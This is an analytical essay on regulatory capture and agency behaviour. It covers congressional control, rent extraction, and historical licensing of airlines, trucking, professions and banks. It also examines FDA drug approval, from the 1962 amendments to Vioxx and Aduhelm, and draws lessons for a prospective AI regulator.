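Politicians who create an agency cannot count on correcting it later. Suppose that the House of Representatives wants companies to run three safety tests, the Senate wants five and the president wants eight, and that they agree on a law intended to produce five. If the agency demands seven, the House and Senate want to return to five, but the president prefers seven and vetoes the change. If the agency demands ten, all three want fewer. But the president likes six tests as much as ten and will veto anything below six, so the new law requires between six and eight. In both cases, Congress can restore the original five only by overriding a veto.

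*Structure and Process, Politics and Policy* (McCubbins, Noll and Weingast, 1989) explains why American agencies have slow and elaborate procedures. An agency that must announce its plans, invite comments and defend its decision in writing cannot surprise Congress. The delay gives affected groups time to complain to their representatives before anything changes.

Procedures can also favour one side. A company must prove that a new drug is safe before selling it, whereas for most chemicals, when McCubbins and colleagues wrote, the government had to prove danger before it could stop a sale. That rule favoured chemical companies over environmentalists. Funding has a similar effect, because an agency that can pay for its own research depends less on well-organised groups for information.

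Once an agency is running, legislators seldom inspect its work themselves. In 1984, McCubbins and Thomas Schwartz compared such inspections to police patrols and argued that legislators prefer fire alarms, meaning complaints from people whom the agency's decisions affect. This saves legislators time, but the people who complain have an interest in the outcome. Bawn (1994), in *Bureaucratic Accountability for Regulatory Decisions*, pointed out that these people usually want more extreme policies than Congress does. Established groups at least have a reason to be honest, because they have a reputation to lose, but disorganised groups may have to spend money just to find out what the agency is doing.

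The theory that Congress uses procedures to favour chosen groups did badly in one test. *Administrative Procedures and Political Control of the Bureaucracy* examined public comments on a reform of doctors' fees under Medicare, the American health insurance programme for older people. The agency in charge responded more to doctors who expected lower fees than to the reform's intended beneficiaries, whom the comment procedure should have favoured if the theory were right. Congress may have influenced the agency in other ways.

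The president has a simpler tool, since he can dismiss the heads of most agencies without asking Congress. The Supreme Court strengthened this power in June 2026, ruling six to three that Congress could not protect members of the Federal Trade Commission from dismissal at will. The reasoning probably extends to most commissions that issue binding rules, judge cases or sue companies, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026). The court exempted the Federal Reserve because of its distinct history. An American AI commission with real power would therefore probably answer to the president, even if Congress wrote protections for its members into law. Congress could still require a quorum or a supermajority vote, but either rule could leave the agency unable to act.

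A president also needs the career staff to carry out his wishes. Golden (2000), in *What Motivates Bureaucrats?*, studied four agencies under President Reagan, whose appointees often wanted to reverse the agencies' earlier policies. Most career officials went along with policies they disliked. Lawyers in the Justice Department's civil rights division, who had a strong professional identity, argued back more.

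### Threats as a way to raise money

In Stigler's theory, politicians give industries profitable rules in return for support. Politicians can also threaten an industry with a harmful rule and collect support for dropping it, which McChesney (1988), in *Rent Extraction and Rent Creation in the Economic Theory of Regulation*, called rent extraction. A company facing a rule that would cost it $50 million might gladly give $1 million to the campaigns of legislators who could stop it. It would still end up $1 million worse off than if nobody had proposed the rule. The company is often protecting ordinary profit, not a rent that a government rule created. Threats take politicians little effort, though they must occasionally carry one out if companies are to believe them.

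McChesney's main example was a rule on used-car warranties that Congress ordered the Federal Trade Commission to start writing in 1975 and then vetoed in 1982. The car dealers' association gave money to 89 percent of the 251 legislators who supported the veto and ran for re-election that year, compared with 22 percent of the 125 who opposed it. The figures fit rent extraction, but the dealers may just have been backing politicians who agreed with them. It is harder to explain the brewing industry's payments that way. In 1985 it was paying members of the tax-writing committees $2,000 to appear at its meetings, although nobody was seriously proposing a higher tax on beer.

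McChesney meant his theory to supplement the older ones, as an Independent Institute review of his later book *Money for Nothing* noted, but the two kinds of theory predict different things. A captured regulator gives the industry rules that the industry wants to keep. Under rent extraction, the industry faces one threat after another, pays to make each go away, and would prefer that politicians lost the power to threaten it.

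### Predictions for an AI regulator

An AI regulator is most likely to be too cautious if developers need its permission before releasing a model and the public can trace an accident to a model that it approved. Its caution would probably fall hardest on entrants, because many customers and journalists notice when officials delay a famous company's model, but hardly anyone notices when they delay a start-up's. Large companies might therefore get faster decisions even without capturing the regulator, so faster decisions alone would be weak evidence of entry-barrier capture. The prediction about entrants would be wrong if the agency handled borderline models from unknown companies as quickly as those from famous ones.

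Excessive leniency is more likely in an agency that only tests models and issues warnings. A developer knows its model better than the testers do and can publicly embarrass them over a false alarm, but it has no reason to publicise a danger they missed. Testers who expect to seek their next job in the same small field have particular reason to avoid that embarrassment. Politicians may add to the pressure if they fear that a delay will help a foreign rival. If Leaver's model is right, leniency should shrink as more informed outsiders watch the agency. That is a reason to publish the evidence behind favourable results as well as unfavourable ones, so that outside experts can find both kinds of mistake. If agencies with secret results and short-term staff proved as willing to issue unwelcome warnings as other agencies, Leaver's explanation would not apply to AI.

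A major accident could make a lenient agency much stricter, as in Peltzman's model. When catastrophes are rare, an official's wrongful approvals may never be exposed, but after the first disaster, another could end her career.

Niskanen and Dunleavy disagree about whether the agency would try to widen its remit. Suppose it could set its own compute threshold, and more developers crossed it as training became cheaper. Niskanen's theory implies that officials would leave the threshold where it was and ask for more staff. Dunleavy's implies that they would raise it, or hand the smaller developers to private auditors, and oversee only the most advanced models themselves. The evidence on budgets favours Dunleavy, at least for senior staff. I would expect the agency to seek a wider remit only if the extra work brought prestige and little risk of public failure.

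 Research on the newest models would fit that description, and handling complaints from chatbot users would not.

Pressure to widen the regulator's remit could also come from outside the agency. Ball expects teachers, doctors, lawyers and media companies to lobby any central AI regulator for limits on products that compete with them, such as a rule that a licensed professional must check an AI system's work. Funding may not grow with the remit. Ball noted in 2025 that Congress had underfunded the bureau that enforces export controls on AI chips, even though both parties supported the controls. An agency with more duties but no more money would have to rely more on what companies told it.

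The agency is most likely to follow the president or a minister over its own experts when that politician can dismiss its head, when the law sets no clear test for a decision, and when the experts' findings stay secret. The same conditions make rent extraction easy, because a company cannot show that it has met an unpublished standard. The American government's informal interventions in model releases in 2026 met most of these conditions. Unlike the officials Golden studied, AI experts can easily find better-paid work elsewhere, so their threats to resign are believable. But such a threat will worry a politician only if the public would learn the reason for the resignation.

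Under this kind of political control, a regulator's decisions should follow a company's standing with the government more closely than the company's test results. The prediction would fail if an agency repeatedly published findings that embarrassed the president and its head kept the job.

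## Did licences for airlines, trucks, banks and professions keep newcomers out?

Entry-barrier capture should be easiest to find where a company needs official permission to compete. American airlines, trucking companies, banks and members of many professions needed such permission for much of the twentieth century. The strongest evidence that licences protected incumbents comes from airlines and trucking, but Stigler's theory does not easily explain why both licensing systems ended.

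### Forty years without a new national airline

From 1938 to 1978, an airline generally needed a certificate from the Civil Aeronautics Board to carry passengers between states. The airlines had lobbied for the law that created this system, and it gave certificates to the companies that were already flying. A newcomer had to show that the "public convenience and necessity" required its service. The Board applied this test so strictly that it never admitted another national airline, or "trunk" carrier, according to Borenstein and Rose (2013) in *How Airline Markets Work...Or Do They?* Traffic grew by about 15 percent a year until 1977, while mergers cut the number of trunk carriers from 16 to 11. The Board did admit smaller airlines during and after the Second World War, but mostly to routes that fed passengers to the trunk carriers. In 1978 the smaller airlines still had less than 10 percent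 of the traffic.

A Senate subcommittee led by Edward Kennedy counted 79 applications from would-be entrants between 1950 and 1974, none of which the Civil Aeronautics Board granted. The Board could also keep applicants out by delaying a decision. In 1967 the charter company World Airways asked to fly scheduled services from coast to coast at low fares, and the Board waited more than six years before dismissing the application as out of date.

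The Board had no authority over the fares of airlines that stayed within one state, so economists could compare those fares with the ones it regulated. In 1965 the legal scholar Michael Levine compared two routes of similar length. Flying from Boston to Washington cost at least $24.65, while Pacific Southwest Airlines charged $11.43 between Los Angeles and San Francisco in the same kind of aircraft. Southwest Airlines provided a similar example in Texas after 1971. Jordan (1975), in *CAB Regulation and Airline Efficiency*, estimated that regulation raised fares by as much as 50 to 100 percent.

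Los Angeles to San Francisco was the busiest air route in the world, which might explain some of the gap between regulated and unregulated fares. But in 1972 the economist Theodore Keeler estimated what flights should cost under competition. His estimates were within about 3 percent of actual fares on routes outside the Civil Aeronautics Board's control, and regulated fares were 20 to nearly 100 percent above his estimates.

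The airlines did not get rich from these fares, because the Board stopped them from competing on price but had no legal power to limit how often they flew. Suppose a flight with 100 seats costs $6,000 and the fare is $100, so it breaks even with 60 passengers. If the Board raises the fare to $120, it breaks even with 50. Each airline then adds flights to take passengers from the others, until the average plane is half empty and the extra profit has gone. In the early 1960s, planes on the unregulated California routes were over 71 percent full, more than 15 percentage points above the average for trunk carriers. The Board also tried to restrain other kinds of competition. McDonnell's *What caused airline deregulation* quotes two economists who found that it had regulated the amount of meat in a sandwich.

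The fall in fares after 1978 is weaker evidence than it looks. Borenstein and Rose calculated that the average price of flying a mile, adjusted for inflation, fell by 2.0 percent a year in the decade after deregulation and 2.1 percent a year in the decade before. They also found that fares in 2011 were 26 percent lower than the Board's old pricing formula would have set them, a saving of about $31 billion that year. But the formula assumed that planes would be 55 percent full, and by 2011 they were 83 percent full. Adjusting for this eliminates the entire saving. The adjustment makes sense only if airlines would have filled their planes without price competition, and the California record suggests that many would not have. The comparison between California and the East Coast in the 1960s remains better evidence.

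### What a trucking permit was worth

The Interstate Commerce Commission (ICC) controlled entry to interstate trucking from 1935. The ICC usually refused an application if existing companies could show that a new rival would harm them, for example by lowering their profits (Rose 1988, *An Economic Assessment of Surface Freight Transportation Deregulation*). It also let trucking companies set their rates jointly.

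Trucking companies could sell their permits, so sale prices indicate how much the barrier to entry was worth. In the mid-1970s, the average permit in one set of sales fetched $500,000. If buyers wanted a 10 percent return, they expected the permit alone to bring in about $50,000 a year. The Interstate Commerce Commission began admitting newcomers freely in the late 1970s, and Congress confirmed most of its reforms in 1980. By 1982 the average price was $15,000. There was a recession that year, but a recession alone could hardly explain a 97 percent drop.

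Share prices also suggest that regulation protected established trucking companies from competition. *The Incidence of Regulatory Rents in the Motor Carrier Industry* (Rose, 1985) found that announcements of deregulation reduced trucking companies' expected profits by 8 to 19 percent of each firm's total value. If regulation had only kept an unstable industry in order, as the industry maintained, investors should not have expected deregulation to cost established companies so much.

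Drivers shared in the rents, so the barrier had a second well-organised group to defend it. Before deregulation, members of the Teamsters, the main truckers' union, earned about 50 percent more than non-union drivers. Rose (1987), in *Labor Rent Sharing and Regulation*, found that this premium fell to less than 30 percent afterwards, which cost union drivers between $950 million and $1.6 billion a year.

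Some defenders of the permits had not profited much from them. A company that bought a permit for $500,000 in 1975 had already paid the seller for the future rents, so it could expect only an ordinary return, but it would still lose the $500,000 if the government abolished the permit. Gordon Tullock called this the transitional gains trap, in which the first owners collect the rents and later owners defend the rule to avoid a loss.

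The number of interstate trucking companies rose from 16,000 in 1975 to over 33,000 in 1985. The effect of deregulation on prices is less clear from national figures. After inflation, the main regulated carriers' revenue for carrying a ton one mile fell by 14 percent between 1978 and 1984, but it had already fallen by 18 percent between 1970 and 1978. A study of ten companies in Florida, which ended its own controls in 1980, found that rates fell by 15 percent. This is more convincing because the study allowed for fuel prices and the type of shipment.

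### When the profession runs the board

States license occupations mainly through boards, which members of the occupation often control. In North Carolina, six of the dental board's eight members were practising dentists elected by other dentists. When beauty salons and mall kiosks began whitening teeth cheaply, dentists complained to the board, mostly about the low prices. Few mentioned harm to customers. The board sent at least 47 letters ordering people to stop, and the cheap services largely disappeared from the state.

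The Federal Trade Commission treated this as an illegal restraint of trade. In *North Carolina State Board of Dental Examiners v. FTC* (2015), the Supreme Court ruled six to three that a board controlled by people active in the market it regulates is exempt from competition law only if the state actively supervises it. Few cases come closer to meeting Carpenter and Moss's standard, because the record shows both the incumbents' complaints and what those complaints achieved.

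One board's behaviour is weak evidence about licensing in general. The economists Morris Kleiner and Alan Krueger found in 2013 that 29 percent of American workers needed a government licence for their jobs, and that licensed workers earned about 18 percent more than similar unlicensed workers. But part of that gap may come from differences in skill or ambition that a survey doesn't measure.

In *A Welfare Analysis of Occupational Licensing in U.S. States*, Kleiner and Soltas (2022) studied occupations that some states license and others do not. Licensing raised wages and hours but reduced the number of people employed. Customers valued the licensed service more, but the extra value made up for only 80 percent of the increase in price. If a licence raised the price of a haircut by $10, for example, customers would on average think the haircut worth $8 more. Workers' higher wages covered only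 60 percent of what it cost them to qualify. Overall, licensing destroyed 12 percent of the value that workers and customers get from the occupation beyond what it costs them.

Workers bore 70 percent of this loss, which seems odd if licensing exists to enrich them. One explanation is that new requirements often exempt people who are already practising, who then get the higher wages without the training that newcomers must pay for. This would fit entry-barrier capture well, but an average over all workers cannot confirm it.

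The results are also weak evidence about occupations that every state licenses, such as medicine and law, as the Minneapolis Fed's *The Negative Value of a Job License* points out. Bad practitioners can do the most harm in those occupations. The economic historians Marc Law and Sukkoo Kim studied how licensing began in 11 occupations, including medicine, in the late nineteenth and early twentieth centuries. They asked whether licensing laws appeared where professionals were best organised or where customers had most trouble judging quality, and whether the laws then reduced entry. They concluded in 2005 that the evidence fitted consumer protection better than capture. As medicine became more scientific and people moved to cities where they knew few others, patients had more to gain from a guarantee of competence.

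Law and Kim's result and the dental case are compatible, because a licence can begin as a useful guarantee and later help its holders keep out cheaper competitors, especially if they control the licensing board.

### The missing banks

A new American bank needs a state or federal charter and, in practice, federal deposit insurance. In his doctoral thesis in the 1960s, Peltzman found that the insurance requirement had substantially reduced the number of new banks. His supervisor, Stigler, still believed at the time that regulation had little effect of any kind. According to a story retold in Conversable Economist, Stigler told him to return in six months "with the right answer", but Peltzman never found a different one.

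Entry later recovered, and about 100 new banks opened in a typical year from 1990 until the financial crisis. From 2010 to 2013, the average was about three. Roisin McCord and Edward Prescott of the Federal Reserve Bank of Richmond showed in 2014 that this lack of entry explained much of the fall in the number of banks. Entry had not collapsed like this in the banking crisis of the late 1980s, and they suggested that new regulation was a likely cause. In 2009, the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) had extended its special supervision of new banks from three years to seven, with higher capital requirements throughout.

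Robert Adams and Jacob Gramlich, economists at the Federal Reserve Board, blamed the fall in new banks on low interest rates and a weak economy. Small banks depend on paying depositors less than they earn on loans. When market rates are 5 percent, a bank can attract deposits at 3 percent, but when market rates are near zero, it has no room to pay less. They estimated from county data for 1976 to 2013 that at least three-quarters of the fall would have happened without any change in regulation.

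Later events fit neither explanation well. The FDIC returned to three years of special supervision in 2016, but only a handful of banks opened in most of the following years. Short-term interest rates rose above 5 percent in 2023, but only about half a dozen banks opened that year and about as many in 2024. This counts against low rates as the whole explanation, although 2023 was an unusually bad year to start a bank. Silicon Valley Bank had just failed, and short-term rates were higher than long-term ones, which squeezes the profits of a bank that borrows short-term and lends long-term.

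Applications for new bank charters rose in 2025, under an administration that wanted to grant more of them. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which charters national banks, said it had received 14 applications that year, nearly as many as in the previous four years combined. Several came from cryptocurrency companies, which had a new reason to apply after Congress passed a law on stablecoins, digital tokens tied to the dollar. In December the office conditionally approved five of these companies for trust charters. Trust banks don't usually take insured deposits or make ordinary loans, so they will do little to replace the missing small lenders.

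Even if regulation caused much of the collapse, regulatory capture may not have been the reason. An FDIC study found that about 13 percent of the banks founded between 2000 and 2008 later failed, compared with about 5 percent of small established banks. Officials who had just paid for those failures had a strong reason to distrust newcomers, even if no incumbent asked them to. The episode is at least as consistent with officials' fear of approving banks that would later fail as with capture by incumbents trying to keep newcomers out.

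### Why did the protection end?

Congress deregulated airlines in 1978 and trucking in 1980. Stigler's theory gives little reason to expect this if airlines and trucking companies were strong enough to win protection in the 1930s and keep it for 40 years. Most airlines opposed the change at first, although United, the largest, supported it. The main trucking association and the Teamsters fought trucking deregulation before the ICC, in court and in Congress. Small truckers, consumer groups and big customers such as Sears and DuPont supported it. Some companies inside the trucking association also wanted freer rules, which made it harder for the association to speak for the whole industry.

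In *The Economic Theory of Regulation after a Decade of Deregulation*, Peltzman (1989) defended a revised version of the theory, arguing that regulation can destroy the rents it creates. In his 1976 model, a regulator keeps prices high because the industry's profit brings political support. But when airlines spent each fare increase on extra flights, higher fares no longer raised their profits. Keeping fares high then annoyed passengers and brought politicians little support in return. Peltzman's theory therefore predicts deregulation where the rents have disappeared, or where the industry would do better without the rules.

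Railways fit this prediction. They earned a return of less than 2 percent on their investment in the 1970s, partly because the ICC made it hard to close unprofitable lines, and they lobbied for deregulation. Airlines fit fairly well, though the theory doesn't explain the timing. Their planes had been flying half empty since the early 1970s, and Borenstein and Rose found no entirely satisfactory explanation of why reform came in 1978. Trucking hardly fits, because permits were still selling for half a million dollars in the mid-1970s. Peltzman acknowledged it was a difficult case for him.

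Peltzman had seen the trucking lobby's influence in 1971, when he worked for President Nixon's Council of Economic Advisers and sat on a committee of federal agencies considering changes to transport regulation, as he recalls in an essay in *George Stigler 50 Years Later* (Lancieri, Zingales and colleagues, 2022). He and some other members wanted more competition among trucks and railways, while others resisted. Gerald Ford, then the Republican leader in the House of Representatives, told the committee that most congressional districts had truckers and a Teamsters branch, and the plan went no further. Four years later Ford was president and wanted a deregulation bill on his desk within 18 months. Peltzman attributes the change to inflation, which had made falling prices politically valuable, and to the cost of rescuing bankrupt railways, which ran to billions of dollars.

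The political scientists Martha Derthick and Paul Quirk gave more credit to ideas. In their account, economists had documented the waste for years, Kennedy's hearings publicized it in 1975, and reformers whom presidents appointed to the agencies started deregulating before Congress acted. McDonnell argues that ideas and interests both mattered, because legislators leave an agency alone only while it causes them no trouble. That seems right, but it also weakens the theory's predictions, since almost any reform can look in hindsight like the result of some political shock. Peltzman himself wrote that economists still lack a good theory of why regulation begins and ends.

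Protection lasted longer in industries that drew less public attention. Most states kept regulating trucking within their borders until Congress overrode them in 1994. Occupational licensing boards, such as those for cosmetology, were never the subject of famous Senate hearings, and the share of workers who needed a licence grew from about 5 percent in the early 1950s to 29 percent by the 2000s.

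### What applies to a safety licence for AI

The Civil Aeronautics Board and the ICC could refuse a newcomer because it would take business from existing companies. A law that licensed AI models for safety would not allow refusal on that ground, and a rejected developer could ask a court to check the evidence of danger. The forty years without a new national airline are therefore a poor guide to how AI licensing would turn out. They would be a better guide if the law also required the agency to consider whether the country needed another developer, or whether competition was forcing companies to cut corners, because the agency could then refuse a newcomer for harming incumbents.

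Delay is a danger under either kind of licence. If an AI agency took much longer to answer applications from new developers than from established companies, with no difference in risk to justify it, that would resemble the treatment of World Airways.

Incumbents have often defended entry controls on safety grounds. Before 1978, many veterans of the airline industry warned that deregulation would make flying more dangerous, according to the Transportation Research Board. The Federal Aviation Administration kept its safety rules, and Borenstein and Rose report little evidence that economic regulation had affected safety much. In trucking, Rose found that accidents per mile continued to fall in the 1980s. Limiting the number of companies seems to have been a poor way to prevent crashes. But early evidence suggested that new trucking companies had worse safety records than established ones, and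 new banks failed more often. An AI agency might therefore have good reasons to check newcomers more strictly, and stricter checks alone would not be a sign of capture.

Occupational and bank licences are closer to what AI would need, because they are supposed to test competence or soundness. The evidence that they cause harm is more mixed, and it suggests that it matters who decides. A board of frontier developers' employees that could declare a cheaper rival's methods unsafe would have the same incentives as North Carolina's dentists. Kleiner and Soltas's estimates apply less well to AI, because they measure quality by what customers will pay, and customers pay little for protection that mostly benefits strangers. If an AI licence prevented a disaster for people who had never used the model, their method would miss most of the benefit.

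Model licences are unlikely to be traded openly, so researchers may have no market price to compare with that of the $500,000 trucking permit. They could still study share prices, as Rose did. Evidence that a licensing law was likely to pass would support entry-barrier capture if it raised the value of the largest developers while investors withdrew from smaller ones, and would count against entry-barrier capture if the large developers lost value too. But the large developers could also gain value because investors expected the law to prevent a catastrophe at one company that would have caused a public backlash against the others.

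## Is drug approval too friendly to companies or too cautious?

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) is the agency most often suggested as a model for licensing AI. It judges whether a product is safe and effective and, unlike the Civil Aeronautics Board, has no legal reason to consider whether the market needs another seller. For half a century, some critics have accused it of keeping good medicines from dying patients, and others of serving drug companies.

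A company with a new drug first tests it on animals and then asks the FDA for permission to test it on people. Phase I trials, usually in a few dozen healthy volunteers, test for toxic effects. Phase II trials try the drug on a larger group of patients, and phase III trials compare it with a placebo or an existing treatment in hundreds or thousands of people. FDA scientists then study the results, often reanalysing the data, and decide whether the company may sell the drug. They can later demand more trials, add warnings or withdraw the approval. In *An FDA for AI?*, Carpenter and Ezell (2024) call this combination of compulsory tests and a veto "approval regulation".

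### From a power to block to a licence

In 1938, after a medicine made with a poisonous solvent had killed about 100 people, Congress first required companies to show that new drugs were safe. Under that law, a company could start selling its drug unless the FDA objected within a fixed period of at most 180 days, so an official who did nothing let the drug through.

In 1959 Senator Estes Kefauver began hearings on companies that charged high prices for new drugs hardly better than old ones. His proposals might have failed without thalidomide, a sedative that caused thousands of babies, mostly in Europe, to be born with deformed limbs. Frances Kelsey, an FDA reviewer, had kept it off the American market under existing law by repeatedly asking the manufacturer for more data. President Kennedy gave her a medal, and her colleagues saw that the public would remember a reviewer for blocking a dangerous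 drug.

The 1962 amendments required companies to prove that a drug was effective as well as safe, and gave the FDA control over human trials. Previously, a company could sell a new drug if the FDA did not block it by a deadline. The amendments removed the deadline, so a drug now stayed off the market until the FDA licensed it. This was an example of what Wilson called entrepreneurial politics, like the car safety law of 1966. Companies had not asked for the amendments as a barrier against newcomers.

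### Did the 1962 law cost more than it saved?

Peltzman (1973), in *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation*, found that the number of drugs with a new active ingredient reaching the American market fell 61 percent, from an average of 41.5 a year from 1951 to 1962 to 16.1 a year from 1963 to 1970.

Peltzman estimated how many new drugs companies would have introduced without the 1962 amendments by assuming that companies plan research around the market they expect. He fitted an equation to data for 1948 to 1962 that predicted the number of new drugs from recent prescriptions, spending on doctors and the stock of drugs already developed. With data from later years, the equation predicted about 41 new drugs a year, so he attributed the entire fall in new drugs to the amendments.

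The forecast rests on only fifteen years of data, and the number of new drugs had already dropped from 63 in 1959 to 27 just before the law passed. But the equation tracked that drop closely, and a comparison with Britain also suggests that the law reduced the number of new drugs. The United States introduced 1.13 times as many new drugs as Britain in 1960–61 but only 0.52 times as many in 1966–71. If anything, this comparison understates the law's effect, because Britain also tightened its checks after thalidomide, and British companies abandoned some drugs because they could not afford to test them for American approval.

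Having fewer new drugs would have been good for patients if the missing ones were useless. Peltzman reasoned that doctors misled by exaggerated claims would stop prescribing a drug once they saw that it didn't work. Yet drugs introduced in 1960–62 had the same share of their markets, 8.3 percent, after four years as after one. He concluded that the law had saved patients little money on useless drugs. He weighed that saving against the value of the missing drugs, which he estimated from how much more than the price patients would have paid for them. He put the net loss at between $330 million and $400 million a year and compared it to a tax of 5 to 10 percent on all prescriptions.

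This calculation assumes that doctors can tell within four years whether a drug works. Many patients recover without treatment, and others get worse whatever they take, so one doctor's experience is a poor guide. Based on a National Academy of Sciences review of medicines from before 1962, the FDA judged about 1,050 of some 3,400 products ineffective, although doctors had prescribed many of them for years. Peltzman had a partial answer, because he had studied only drugs with new ingredients, and many of the ineffective products were combinations of old ones. But even among the drugs he studied, he used American Medical Association reviews to class 16 of the 80 from 1960–62 as doubtful or no better than a cheaper alternative, compared with 9 of the 94 from 1964–70. He did not think the difference was statistically reliable.

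The article also left out safety. William Wardell, a pharmacologist who campaigned against the American "drug lag", estimated in the 1970s that the heart drug practolol, which British doctors could already prescribe, might save 10,000 American lives a year. In 1975 its manufacturer withdrew it from general use because it had damaged patients' eyes and abdomens. Similar drugs did save many heart patients, so Wardell was right that delay led to deaths, though his example was unlucky.

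Later research on medical devices suggests that the information from compulsory tests can be worth the delay. Grennan and Town (2015), in *Regulating Innovation with Uncertain Quality*, compared the United States with Europe, where companies could sell heart stents after much less testing. They estimated that American requirements were close to the best balance between information and delay, and that Europeans would have gained from more testing. Peltzman's evidence that the 1962 law greatly reduced the number of new drugs is still strong, but his estimate of the harm to patients is much less secure.

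### Faster decisions for familiar companies

The economist Lacy Glenn Thomas found in a 1990 study that the 1962 amendments reduced innovation more at small companies than at large ones. Mary Olson later found that drugs approved from 1990 to 1992 got through review faster if they came from companies with more employees and more previous applications. Stigler would have taken both results as signs of capture.

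Carpenter showed that a neutral agency could produce the same pattern. In his 2004 model, a reviewer's uncertainty about a drug's danger falls as evidence comes in:

uncertainty after t months = 1 / (1/s + t/σ²)

Here s is her uncertainty at the start, measured as a variance, and σ² is the random variation in each month's evidence. Suppose σ² is 12, and s is 6 for a company she has never dealt with and 4 for one she knows well. She needs four months to bring her uncertainty down to 2 for the unknown company's drug, and three months for the familiar company's. A familiar company can get a faster decision even if its safety record is slightly worse than average, because she knows better what to expect from it.

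Because the pressure comes from untreated patients, the first drug for a disease can also get a faster decision than a better one that follows. If 100,000 people have a disease and the first drug helps 40 percent of them, 60,000 are still untreated. A second drug that helps 60 percent of patients would help 36,000 of those, fewer than the 40,000 helped by the first, so the agency faces less pressure to approve it. People with AIDS behaved much as the model assumes. They protested against the FDA's slow approvals, but when the first AIDS drug, AZT, went on sale at $8,000 a year, they protested at the New York Stock Exchange.

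Carpenter suggested a way to tell his explanation from capture. If familiarity explains the advantage of large companies, the advantage should shrink or vanish once researchers control for the number of drugs each company has submitted before. The speed of first approvals should also depend on how well patients are organised, whereas under capture theory it should depend on how well companies are organised. The test on company size is imperfect, because a company with many past applications has also had more chances to make friends at the agency and to learn how to prepare a good file.

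The pattern is reversed for the first entrants in medical devices. Stern (2017), in *Innovation under regulatory uncertainty*, found that the first maker of a new kind of high-risk device waited 7.2 months (34 percent) longer for approval than later makers, or about 28 months instead of 21. Technical novelty explained little of the difference, but waits shortened after the FDA published guidance on what evidence it wanted. The share of poorly funded companies was also 25 to 52 percent lower among first entrants than among later ones, according to Smith School of Business' *Counting the Costs and Opportunities of Medical Tech Regulation*.

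In Carpenter's model, the reviewer learns about companies, but what she learns from one company's product doesn't help her judge a rival's. For a new kind of device, the first applicant and the agency have to work out which tests make sense, and rivals can then use those tests without repeating the work. Drug trials follow methods that the FDA settled decades ago, so the agency has less to learn from the first company. An agency that has to invent its tests as it goes along may therefore penalise pioneers, including large ones.

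Lighter rules seem to help small companies. In the Cato Institute's *Regulating the Innovators*, the economist Parker Rogers reported that after the FDA eased approval for some types of device, innovation increased, especially among small and inexperienced companies, and safety did not worsen. But the FDA chose which devices to deregulate, and presumably chose ones it already understood, so the result is weak evidence of what would happen if it stopped checking unfamiliar ones.

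### What the companies' fees bought

In 1992 Congress let the FDA charge companies for reviewing their drugs, and in return the agency promised to decide faster. It aimed to decide 90 percent of applications within a year for ordinary drugs and within six months for important ones. Harvard Magazine's *Prescription for Error?* (2008) noted that Congress cut the ordinary limit to ten months in 1997, and that critics had warned from the start that the FDA would come to depend on drug companies for money. By 2008 fees paid for about half the cost of reviewing new drugs. The fee for a full application was about $4.7 million in the 2026 fiscal year, and a company owes it even if the FDA turns the drug down. Small businesses can usually avoid the fee on their first application, so it does less to keep new companies out.

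The average FDA review fell from 33 months in 1991 to 19 months in 2001, according to KFF Health News' *Medications Approved by FDA Under Deadlines Set by Congress*. In 2008 the economists Tomas Philipson, Ernst Berndt and two colleagues estimated that the extra speed was worth $14 billion to $31 billion, including companies' profits. They valued a year of life at $100,000, so this equaled 140,000 to 310,000 years of life. They also estimated that patients lost at most 56,000 years of life to drugs that the FDA approved under the fee system and companies later withdrew as unsafe.

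That upper limit is based on the assumption that the fees caused all the harm from the withdrawn drugs, even though a slower review might have approved those drugs too. The estimate of the benefits is less solid than it looks, because it comes from drug sales rather than a count of patients who lived longer. Still, the comparison makes it unlikely that faster review did more harm than good.

The deadlines may still have caused harm. Carpenter, Evan James Zucker and Jerry Avorn reported in 2008 that the FDA approved many drugs in the last weeks before a deadline, and that 14 percent of these later had serious safety problems, compared with 3 percent of others. The FDA found mistakes in their data. KFF Health News' *Revised Study Maintains Link Between FDA Approvals Made Soon Before Deadlines, Safety* gave the corrected figures as 15 percent of 88 drugs approved near a deadline and 5 percent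 of 226 others. These percentages represent only about 13 and 11 drugs, so reclassifying a few warnings could change the result substantially.

Haste is a more plausible explanation than difficulty for why drugs approved near the FDA's deadline caused more problems. Difficult drugs do take longer to review, but *News Briefs*, a medical newsletter, reported that drugs approved after the FDA missed its deadline did not have the same high rate of problems.

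In *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion* (2012), Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues again linked deadlines to later safety problems. In *Time Enough for Safety*, Schick, Lanthier and Nardinelli replied that the link was neither robust nor statistically significant once they had corrected errors in the data and allowed for other differences between drugs. Nardinelli was an FDA economist, and the agency had an interest in that result, but the number of unsafe drugs was small enough that researchers could honestly disagree.

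Officials also seem to rush when no company has paid for a deadline. Cohen, Gurun and Li (2020), in *Internal Deadlines, Drug Approvals, and Safety Problems*, found that approvals in several countries bunch at the ends of months, in December and before national holidays, and that drugs approved at those times have more harmful side effects. In a brief for the Cato Institute, they estimated that rushed reviews cause between 1,400 and 9,000 deaths a year. If they are right, some wrongful approvals happen because officials want to finish pending work, and ending company fees would not prevent those.

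### Vioxx and Aduhelm

Two drugs did more than any statistics to convince people that the FDA was too lenient. The first was Vioxx, a Merck painkiller that the agency approved in 1999 after a six-month review. A trial published in 2000 found several times as many heart attacks among patients taking Vioxx as among those taking an older painkiller. Merck argued that this was because the older drug protected the heart, and the FDA did not get a heart attack warning onto the label until 2002. Merck withdrew Vioxx in 2004, after another trial confirmed the danger. David Graham, a safety officer at the FDA, estimated that Vioxx had caused between 88,000 and 140,000 cases of serious heart disease in the United States.

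The worst failure in the Vioxx case came after the approval, when the FDA was slow to act on new evidence. Graham told the Senate that the officials who had approved a drug also controlled what the agency did about its dangers, so issuing a warning meant admitting a mistake. His account, which the FDA disputed, is close to what Leaver's model of officials who avoid embarrassment would predict. The FDA also lacked the legal power to impose new wording on a label until Congress granted it in 2007, so it had to negotiate with Merck for more than a year.

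Aduhelm, Biogen's treatment for Alzheimer's disease, is a better example of a lenient approval. Biogen stopped its two main trials in 2019 because they seemed certain to fail, but later decided that one of them had shown a small benefit. In November 2020, ten of the FDA's 11 outside advisers said this trial was not enough to show the drug worked, and the eleventh was uncertain. The FDA approved Aduhelm anyway in June 2021, because the drug removed a protein from the brain that might be connected with the disease. Three advisers resigned. A congressional investigation found that FDA staff had worked unusually closely with Biogen, including on a joint briefing document for the advisers.

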